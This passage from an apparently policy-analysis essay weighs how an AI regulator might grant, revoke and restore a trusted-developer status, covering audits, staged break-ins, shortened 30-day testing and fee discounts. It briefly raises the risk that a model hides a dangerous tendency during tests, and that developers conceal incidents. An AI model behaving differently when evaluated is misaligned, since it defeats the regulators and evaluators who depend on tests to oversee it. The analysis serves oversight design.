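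If the developer passes in January, and a new audit and the full test of Model D are also clean, it could regain the status in February. The regulator might then make more random visits for a year, since staff may be most careful just after losing a status. A fixed wait would suit this industry badly, because at this pace the developer would release about 20 models during OSHA's five-year wait after a wilful violation, and the monitoring that failed would probably be out of use long before the wait ended.

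The staged break-ins come close to measuring vigilance directly, because they test whether staff notice trouble. They can't show whether Model D has a dangerous tendency that it hides during tests. The 30-day test makes that problem worse, because evaluators have less time to find such a tendency in models from the developers they trust most.

A regulator could avoid this by offering a benefit that leaves testing unchanged, so that recognised developers would be as likely to be caught as any others. Illinois, for example, charges large developers for the cost of running its law and could charge recognised ones less. But a small discount would hardly matter to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, whereas 60 days might matter a great deal, since Amodei considers even six weeks a substantial delay. A larger benefit would also give developers more to gain by hiding an incident that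 could make them lose the status.
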